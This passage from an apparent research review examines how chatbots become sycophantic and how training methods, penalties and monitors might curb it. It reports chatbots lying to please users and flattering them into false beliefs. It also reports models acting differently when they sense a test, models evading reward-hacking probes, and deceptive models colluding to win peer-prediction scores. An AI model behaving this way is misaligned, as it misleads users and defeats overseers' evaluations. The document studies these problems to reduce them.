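A rater who sees only a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot's words can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Letting real people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so their method simulates the consequences. A simulated user makes a decision based on the chatbot's reply, a language model serving as a "world model" generates the outcome, and then an evaluator rates the exchange.

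A shopper needs an 8K television and asks a chatbot about a set that isn't 8K. A suitable purchase is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that the set is 8K and leaves the shopper 95% sure of it, the shopper expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying. An honest reply leads to no purchase, worth 0, so a rating given on the spot favours the lie. If the world model assigns the set a 10% chance of being 8K, the purchase has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and a rating based on that estimate favours the honest reply.

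Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight works even with an inaccurate world model. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it is. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 40%, the purchase's estimated value would still be −0.2, and training would still favor honesty. At 60%, the estimate would be +0.2, and training would reward the false claim again. Simulated hindsight removes the reward for persuading the rater but passes on the simulator's mistakes, which is a serious weakness if the simulator contains the same misconceptions the user holds.

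The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from a larger language model that stood in for people. They then recruited 200 participants for a shopping exercise with ten scenarios. Participants chose from a fixed set of questions, read answers that a chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and they could keep or return it. Those who bought nothing received no further information.

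| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. A company that relied on ordinary satisfaction scores could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

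The benefit for sycophancy looks much smaller. On a general benchmark where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on simulated hindsight lowered it to 0.667. Shopping is also an unusually easy case for hindsight, because a buyer soon finds out what a television can do, whereas someone who suspects a neighbour of spying may never find out for certain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages.

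Real follow-up surveys would avoid the simulator's errors, but they take time and can miss entrenched false beliefs, because the delay helps only if the user has discovered the error by the time the survey arrives. Brooks held his beliefs for about three weeks. A survey in the second week would probably have found him very satisfied, and a reward based on "long-term user satisfaction" would have counted the conversation as a success.

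### Rewarding long-run well-being

One way around this problem is to base the reward on how users' lives go, regardless of what they think of the chatbot. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being, which includes less regret, steady progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. They would keep the ordinary reward for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once.

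Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. Over several weeks, the same reply can stop the user from facing the situation, yet a rater who judges one reply at a time would never mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues describe ways of catching this that take very different amounts of work. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, or offering emotional support without endorsing what the user believes. A harder method is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and use the prediction as a reward. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, which requires gathering information from users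 over time.

The easily measured markers need validation, because a reply can have the right features and still do no good. Later outcomes are more meaningful but harder to learn from. If a user feels better after a month and 500 replies, the training process has to assign credit among those replies, and the improvement may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Tracking people's lives also raises privacy concerns, and a company that trains for well-being has to decide what counts as a good life. Anderson and colleagues respond that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons when the chatbot challenges them, and be free to overrule it.

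That answers much of the worry about paternalism but limits the protection. A user who wants to hear that a delusion is true has little reason to switch on a mode that might dispute it. The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody yet knows how many vulnerable users would choose the mode or how well it would work for them.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction removes human approval from the reward. Economists devised it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, as in online surveys and crowdsourcing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models, scoring an answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers.

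1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. The procedure picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict.
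5. The procedure repeats this for every pairing of participants, and with every expert if there are several. A participant's final score is its average as a source.

The researchers pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The procedure never uses the correct answer.

For example, "yes" and "no" might be equally likely to be the correct answer to a question. Two models, the source and the target, each work out the right answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives the target a 50% chance of saying "yes". If the source says "yes", the expert raises this to 68%.

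The source scores ln(0.68/0.50), or about +0.31, if the target's answer is "yes", and ln(0.32/0.50), or about −0.45, if it is "no". An honest source gets the higher score 68% of the time and averages about +0.07. A source that always reports the opposite of its conclusion gets the higher score 32% of the time and averages about −0.21. A source that gives the same stock reply to every question gives the expert no information and scores zero, so evasive answers, like lies, earn less than honest ones.

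Qiu and colleagues restate for this setting a known theorem that honest reporting is incentive compatible, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if all the others answer honestly. Under the same theorem, no other stable outcome gives any participant a higher average reward. The theorem assumes that all the models start with the same view of how likely the various answers are and how they relate to one another. It covers only one participant changing its behaviour at a time, so it doesn't rule out several gaining by lying together.

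Since real models differ in their starting assumptions, the researchers prove a second theorem, which allows for such differences if there are enough participants and experts. The number required of each is at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + k/δ).

Here I limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, and L limits how far models can differ in the probability they give the same answer. The number of possible answers is k, the largest gain from lying the designer will tolerate is ε, and the chance that the guarantee fails is δ. I and L are in natural-log units, so a value of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. With I and L both at 1, four possible answers, a tolerated gain of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it. The main training experiment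 used four participants and one expert, so the case for using the method at that scale depends on the experimental results.

Those participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and one copy had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 across 85 subjects. The researchers first lowered a model's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The model recovered less when a language model judged the quality of the answers instead, even though that judge had 7 billion parameters.

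Peer prediction also reliably told honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't solve the problem alone, which widens the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one.

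A strong expert can therefore be a drawback in peer prediction. In a test of whether scores tracked correctness, the correlation was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones with the larger expert. An ordinary judge of the same size reached 0.24. In comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, peer prediction scored the honest copy higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used.

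Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.66 across scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 across other subjects. It was close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the correlation is higher in technical subjects because models' starting assumptions differ less there. Few of the beliefs in reported spirals concern questions of physics or biology with settled answers, so the method's best results may not carry over to them.

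The scores are also vulnerable to collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, they penalised a single deceiver but favoured deception once two or more of the four were deceptive. Scores from a much smaller expert were more resistant to deception, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A similar problem can arise without collusion, because the score rewards a model for reporting what it has worked out, right or wrong. An error that all the participants learned from similar training data can therefore earn a good score.

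These experiments tested deception, not sycophancy in conversation or belief spirals. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. The closest case to sycophancy was a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead human raters, and peer prediction showed a similar pattern with that model. But the questions came from exams and other standard tests, and no user was pressing an opinion or growing more certain.

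If the prompt includes the user's opinion and every participant agrees with it, the expert can predict the target's answer from the prompt, so every source scores zero. A single participant that disagreed would gain nothing. Honest answers from every participant would score higher, but training might not reach that outcome if all the models start out agreeing with the user. A developer could try hiding the user's opinion from the other participants, which would make copying it a poor way to predict their answers. That could work for a question about vaccines, where models have independent information. It would help less with a question about a neighbour the user finds suspicious, because the other models have no information about him except what the user has said.

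The computing time seems manageable. Scoring the full set of questions with two participants and one expert took 20 to 80 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge.

### What recent system cards report

AI companies usually publish a system card describing how they tested a new model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, its name for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It makes sense to measure both because a model could score perfectly on a sycophancy test by discouraging everyone.

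Such results are harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. According to the same card, Sonnet 5 mentions this possibility significantly more often than earlier models did. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of transcripts from automated behaviour audits, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

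OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. The card cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Neither the audit figures nor this warning is specific to sycophancy. But if a model flatters less when it detects a test, a company could report an improvement that its users never experience. Something similar happened in the 2024 simulations, where the safety data raised test scores while the chatbot went on encouraging vulnerable users.

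## Subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward

Developers who want to keep training models on people's approval can subtract points whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The right penalty is hard to choose, because one that is too small leaves training biased towards agreement, while one that is too large may teach the model to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues use their account of how training raises agreement to derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic.

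### Why training increases agreement

RLHF starts from a base model, which here means one that can already follow instructions but hasn't yet learned from raters' preferences. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

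Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1.0 and correcting earns 0.5, a gap that would arise if raters picked the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. With β = 2, the calculation is:

- Agreeing answers get a weight of 0.3 × e^(2 × 1.0), or about 2.22.
- Correcting answers get a weight of 0.7 × e^(2 × 0.5), or about 1.90.
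- The trained model agrees 2.22/(2.22 + 1.90) of the time, or about 54%.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule behind this. The change in agreement equals the covariance between agreement and e^(βr) across the base model's answers, divided by the average of e^(βr). A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If every answer either agrees or corrects, the rule becomes

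change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z.

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, m1 is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, m0 is the average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72)/4.12, or about 24 percentage points. Agreement rises exactly when m1 is larger than m0.

Because e^(βr) grows so fast, the highest-scoring answers count for much more than typical ones. Suppose corrections still earn 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.2, well below corrections. Gentle training, with β = 0.5, lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. But at β = 2, the charming answers gain enough weight to raise agreement to 50%. A developer who compared only average rewards would wrongly expect training to make the model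 less sycophantic.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-N, amplifies agreement for the same reason. In the first example every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the highest-scoring of four answers is a correction only if all four are. That happens 24% of the time (0.7^4), so the chatbot agrees the other 76%.

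### How raters' choices create the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make agreeing answers score higher as a group than corrections. For each such comparison, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that they do. They prove that the average of these log-odds equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers, provided the reward model can fit raters' choices exactly. If the fit is imperfect, the reward still favours agreement when the raters' bias towards it is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

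The average log-odds and a simple count of wins can favour different answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so they score slightly lower than corrections on average. Counts of how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer, like those that Bhattacharjee and colleagues made, therefore can't show whether a trained reward will favour agreement.

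Raters may favour the answer that agrees with the user whether the user calls a policy a disaster or a triumph, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate won't remove this bias.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

The proposed correction replaces the reward r with r − λA on prompts where the user's stated or implied belief is false, and leaves it alone everywhere else. A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

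λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m1/m0)).

In the first example, m1 is e^2 and m0 is e^1, so λ = 1/2 × ln(e) = 0.5. Agreeing now earns 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as correcting, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with the charming answers, λ is about 0.42, even though agreeing answers have the lower average reward. If training would reduce agreement even without a penalty, the formula sets the penalty to zero.

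Many other changes to the reward would also limit agreement, but Shapira and colleagues prove that this one disturbs the rest of training least. Of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model does, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the model keeps whatever raters taught it about clarity or detail, both among answers that agree and among those that don't.

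Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single λ that holds agreement steady on average across all prompts with false beliefs. But if training raises agreement from 30% to 50% on half the prompts and lowers it from 30% to 10% on the other half, the average doesn't change, so the single penalty is zero. A small group of users whose delusions attract high rewards could go unprotected, much like the gameable 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

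### What the experiments tested

Shapira and colleagues proved their correction mathematically but did not train a model with it. Their experiments test the account of amplification.

The researchers took factual questions from a published sycophancy test and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three, so the larger models were no less biased.

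The different instructions may have affected this result. Answers written to support the user probably sounded warmer and more confident, and a reward model might score them higher for their tone. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment.

Their second test is more convincing because it checks a prediction. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing or disagreeing had the higher average reward, then ran best-of-N with a different chatbot. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing had the higher average reward and fell on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

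### Trials of agreement penalties

The idea of such a penalty predates the proof. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did among answers to the same prompt.

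They tested this by having the chatbot give feedback on 300 poems after the user had said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". When they used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as the number of answers grew, whereas with the penalty its influence shrank. But they didn't retrain the chatbot, so it had no chance to learn ways around the probe.

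A newer trial, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), did include training. It used reinforcement learning with a five-part reward. Four parts reward the model for holding its position under pressure, following the evidence in the prompt, switching sides when the evidence does, and getting facts right. The fifth subtracts points for hedging and for endorsing the opinion the user is pressing.

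On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models. In Llama-3.1 it fell from 71.5% to 55%, so the trained model still agreed with the user more than half the time. These results reflect the whole reward, so the researchers isolated the penalty's effect by retraining Llama-3.1 without it. The model's score for hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.287. The original model had scored no more than about 0.07, so the other four parts of the reward had apparently made its answers vaguer and more agreeable, and the penalty offset this effect. This result is less impressive than the one on the separate test because the same language-comparison tool supplied both the reward and the score.

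Other parts of a reward can also change sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 versions of a model with rewards that emphasised or suppressed particular values, such as mentorship. Of the 20 versions with an emphasised value, 19 were more sycophantic than a neutral baseline, while all 20 with a suppressed value were less sycophantic. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but the pattern suggests that developers should recalculate λ when they change anything else in the reward.

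### Knowing which beliefs are false

The penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to label which beliefs are false. This is simple for quiz questions with an answer key, but a developer who has the key could also reward correct answers directly. Even a test built from such questions can contain unclear cases. One prompt Shapira and colleagues used asks "What is your favorite color?" and has the user suggest blue, which is hard to call a false belief.

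Few of the claims in a delusional spiral can be checked against a known answer, and a user may reveal a belief gradually over many messages without stating it directly. A penalty that depends on labelled falsehoods would probably miss many of these conversations.

One alternative is to grade the model's behavior without deciding whether the user is right. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged and gives praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer could rarely label beliefs on these two subjects true or false.

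Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users push back. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the drop, because many other things changed between the two models, and it warns that its automated graders can misclassify conversations.

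### Sycophancy that the base model already has

The formula for λ keeps agreement at the base model's level but doesn't reduce it below that, so it helps less if the base model is already sycophantic. Recent measurements of base models' sycophancy are discouraging.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, a penalty that kept sycophancy at its earlier level would have had no increase to remove.

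Much of the sycophancy came from instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. During this stage, the score of one of the models, OLMo 3, rose from 52.9% to 83.9% on a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation and reluctance to give direct advice. Preference training added another four points. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3's largest increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. A penalty used only during preference training wouldn't have prevented the increases in the other two stages.

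These results weaken the case for treating raters' preferences as the main source of the problem, but they don't refute the amplification theorems, which say that preference training can increase or decrease agreement depending on the reward. Yang and colleagues note that raters' preferences might still be responsible, because many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training. The small models may have picked up a tendency to agree from those answers.

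A developer could choose a larger λ to push agreement below the base level. In the first example, raising the penalty from 0.5 to about 1.17 would cut agreement from 30% to 10%. But a larger penalty also increases what a model gains by agreeing in ways that avoid it, and the harm a wrongly labelled belief can do.

### Agreement that the detector misses

During training, an automatic detector has to check whether each answer endorses the user's belief. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe like the one Papadatos and Freedman used. Any of these will make mistakes, and training can push the chatbot toward answers that the detector misjudges.

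The detector in the first example might miss one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps because they only imply agreement. The missed answers would make up 3% of the base model's answers and keep their full reward of 1.0, while every other answer would earn 0.5. At β = 2, their share would grow to about 8%. At β = 10, it would reach 82%, but the detector would detect almost no agreement.

Shapira and colleagues expect problems of this kind because neutrality and soft endorsement are hard to tell apart. Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, give this expectation some support. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple penalties based on probes or judging models gave limited protection, and most training runs still ended in hacking. The models first exploited the probe's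 existing errors, then changed their internal activity in ways that evaded it. Papadatos and Freedman had also cautioned that probes can be brittle.

A penalty for agreement is especially likely to miss cases where the chatbot accepts a false premise. If a user asks how to prove that a neighbour is spying, a chatbot can give careful advice about cameras without saying that the neighbour is a spy. Mohsin and colleagues' training reduced emotional validation and evasive advice on a social test by 11 to 18 points, but did not reduce this kind of sycophancy, which researchers call framing. Yang and colleagues found that framing was common before instruction tuning and at every later stage. Selective use of true facts poses a similar problem, since each statement would pass a check for false endorsements.

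### Models that disagree too much

A penalty can also do harm when a developer wrongly labels a user's true belief as false. Suppose the base model agrees with such a belief 90% of the time. With the same rewards and β as in the first example, ordinary training would raise agreement to 96%. The minimal penalty of 0.5 would keep it at 90%, which does little harm. The larger penalty of 1.17 would lower it to about 70%, so the model would contradict a correct user about three times in ten.

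No published trial has measured whether the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose overcorrects, but related methods do. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted that it was wrong. They then tested whether the models would still fix a wrong answer when given real evidence. The training made Llama-3.1 more resistant to objections, even well-supported ones. On a fact-checking dataset, it gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often.

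The damage wasn't inevitable, since the same training made Llama-3.1 better at both tasks on questions about lesser-known people and things. When the researchers trained it on both skills together, it resisted pressure on the fact-checking dataset 26.4 points more often than before and accepted evidence at least as often. But for every model, combined training failed to improve both skills on at least one of the four datasets. A reward that penalises false agreement therefore probably also needs examples in which the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances its training data in this way to stop models from learning to always disagree.

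A useful check is to state both sides of a question and see whether the model agrees with each. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this while steering a small model, which means altering its internal activity as it writes. Steering away from agreement greatly reduced how often the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It also made the model 20% less likely to affirm established facts, such as that the Earth is round. A test using only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Steering isn't a reward penalty, but a penalty could cause the same problem during training if its detector confused agreement with sycophancy.

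Some proposals try to limit overcorrection through the design of the reward. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests penalising a reply for mirroring the user's emotions only when the similarity passes a threshold. Below that threshold there is no penalty, so becoming hostile earns the model no extra reward. Nobody has tested the proposal. It also addresses only emotional tone, so a reply that calmly endorses a delusion could still go unpenalised.

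Even correct disagreement can be more than users want. In late 2025, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of them, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushback. But its testers found the pushback could "sometimes feel excessive to the user". Anthropic reduced the pushback in Claude Opus 4.5, which changed course in 10%.

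## Adding resistance to conversations to tell truth-seekers from validation-seekers

Pushback that helps one user can annoy another, so no single trained level will suit everyone. Beaumaster and Schrater propose adjusting it during the conversation. Their monitor, the Epistemic Auditor, estimates how sure a user is becoming, adds friction when a belief seems to be hardening, and classifies the user by how they react. It runs alongside the chatbot, so a company could add it without retraining the model.

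### Two users who send the same message

Suppose a growth-seeker and a validation-seeker each type "I think my neighbor is watching me." The first wants to know whether it is true, and the second wants to hear it confirmed. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both. A monitor that adds friction only for validation-seekers couldn't identify them by asking, because everyone who wanted to avoid the friction would claim to be a growth-seeker.

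As with drivers choosing an insurance policy, people's choices can reveal what asking them can't if an option is a worse deal for one type of person than for another. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, employers can't observe ability, but able students earn a degree with less effort. If the extra pay is worth that effort to able students and not to the rest, only able students will get degrees, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if the students learned nothing.

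Friction is supposed to work in a similar way. When a chatbot asks what else could explain the neighbour's behaviour, a growth-seeker may find the question only mildly tiring, or even welcome it. Answering is harder for a validation-seeker, who has to defend a belief they wanted the chatbot to confirm.

### How much friction separates them

Beaumaster and Schrater give each user a payoff equal to the value of the conversation, v, minus the cost of coping with an amount of friction, F. They set that cost four times higher for validation-seekers:

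- A growth-seeker gets v − 0.2F, which is positive when F is below v/0.2, or 5v.
- A validation-seeker gets v − 0.8F, which is negative when F is above v/0.8, or 1.25v.

Any friction between 1.25v and 5v therefore gives growth-seekers a positive payoff and validation-seekers a negative one. The paper suggests a v of about 0.15, so the range runs from about 0.19 to 0.75, and the simulations use F = 0.3. With these values, the growth-seeker's payoff is 0.15 − 0.06 = +0.09, and the validation-seeker's is 0.15 − 0.24 = −0.09.

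This calculation assumes that both types value the conversation equally, but a validation-seeker who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot may value it much more. If v is 0.30 for that person, the payoff under the same friction is +0.06, so they put up with the challenge as a growth-seeker would. This could make the most attached users the hardest to identify.

### What the three propositions prove

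Beaumaster and Schrater's first proposition is that a sycophantic chatbot creates a pooling equilibrium. In their proof, the chatbot picks whichever reply best preserves the opinion the user has voiced, regardless of the user's type, so two users who voice the same opinion get the same reply.

That much is correct, but it describes only the chatbot. A proof of a pooling equilibrium must also show that neither type of user could gain by sending a different message, and this one never analyses the users' choices. The same argument would apply to the paper's impartial chatbot, which also ignores type. If a chatbot were built to please users and could respond to requests, growth-seekers would ask for criticism, validation-seekers would ask for support, and each would get it. Validation-seekers have a reason to hide their type only when a designer wants to give them something they would rather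 avoid.

According to the second proposition, when friction is within the range, growth-seekers do best by accepting it and validation-seekers do best by resisting it. The proof compares each user's payoff with zero but doesn't specify what a user gets by resisting.

The missing payoff could change the result. If resisting spares a user 60% of the friction, in line with the strength of resistance in the simulations, the remaining friction is 0.12. A validation-seeker who resists then gets 0.15 − 0.096 = +0.054, compared with −0.09 from accepting. A growth-seeker who resists gets 0.15 − 0.024 = +0.126, compared with +0.09 from accepting. Both types would resist, so their reactions would not show which type they were.

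The argument can be repaired by assuming that people gain something from taking a challenge seriously, such as a better understanding of the evidence. In this example, engaging fully lowers a growth-seeker's utility by an extra 0.036 and a validation-seeker's by an extra 0.144, so with a benefit between those amounts, only the growth-seeker would engage fully. Such a benefit seems plausible, but the paper makes a different assumption.

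The third proposition covers incentive compatibility and participation. Beaumaster and Schrater argue that a validation-seeker who pretends to accept friction loses 0.24 every round, or 2.4 over ten rounds. One who resists takes the loss only once, after which the Auditor restores an earlier, less certain belief state. This assumes that the restoration is no worse for the user than a single challenge, but someone who came to have a belief confirmed may find losing certainty the worst outcome.

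The participation argument has a more serious flaw. The paper says that both types of user do at least as well by staying as by leaving, yet its second proposition requires the validation-seeker's payoff under friction to be negative. Both statements could hold if friction were rare. With friction in one round out of ten, the validation-seeker's average payoff is 0.15 − 0.024 = 0.126, which is better than having no chatbot but worse than the 0.15 offered by a rival that never challenges them.

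Beaumaster and Schrater consider such a rival and count its high rate of delusional spirals as a reason for users to stay with the original chatbot. The designer wants to prevent spirals, but the validation-seeker's payoff doesn't depend on them. This user wants agreement and can get it from the rival, so the participation constraint fails for the person the scheme is meant to help.

Reducing the friction doesn't solve this. When friction is below 1.25v, the validation-seeker still gets a positive payoff, so the model no longer predicts that they will react differently from the growth-seeker.

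### Evidence for the difference in cost

The fourfold gap in costs is an assumption. To support a smaller gap, Beaumaster and Schrater cite four works on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They report an average effect size of about 0.70 standard deviations and convert it into a cost ratio of 1.86, without giving a formula. They describe the works as meta-analyses, but two are narrative reviews and two report original experiments.

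Research of this kind mostly compares how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. The argument that resistance separates truth-seekers from validation-seekers depends instead on how the two groups respond to the same challenge. People could be strongly biased against unwelcome evidence on average even if everyone found challenges equally unpleasant.

A smaller gap also leaves less room for error. At v = 0.15, the separating range shrinks from 0.19–0.75 at a ratio of 4 to about 0.23–0.43 at a ratio of 1.86. The paper's minimum workable ratio of 1.5 comes from its simulations, but in the algebra any ratio above 1 leaves some separating range. Even at 1.2, which the paper lists as failing, the range is about 0.27–0.33 and includes the chosen friction of 0.3.

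*Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), a study of task-oriented dialogues, provides the closest direct support for friction as a source of information. It found that a model tended to infer users' satisfaction more accurately in conversations with certain kinds of friction. Slowing a conversation down may reveal more about what a user wants, but satisfaction with a task is much easier to infer than a person's motive for asking about a neighbour.

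A small writing experiment offers more direct evidence on whether resistance bothers validation-seekers more than truth-seekers. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones, including one that answered only with Socratic questions. A participant who wanted to think critically found the questions "pretty helpful", while another, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, found them frustrating. The contrast fits the theory, but the second participant was not necessarily seeking validation, since anyone who has already thought a question through might react the same way.

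### What pushback does to beliefs

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a false belief comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued against it. The first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, varied the chatbot's instructions and what participants were told about it.

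| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot argues with evidence | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants see the exchange framed as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

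Only the last version differed clearly from the first, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with evidence, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic.

These results suggest that the content of a challenge matters more than the resistance. Friction in Beaumaster and Schrater's simulations has no content; each dose moves a growth-seeker's belief 30% of the way back to 50%. Someone who starts at 80.5%, the average in the main group of the first experiment, would drop about nine points. Real people moved at least that far when the chatbot gave them evidence, even in a single message, but a conversation without evidence moved them less than half as much. Beaumaster and Schrater suggest that future versions could use a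 second AI to argue against the belief, which would bring friction closer to what worked in these experiments.

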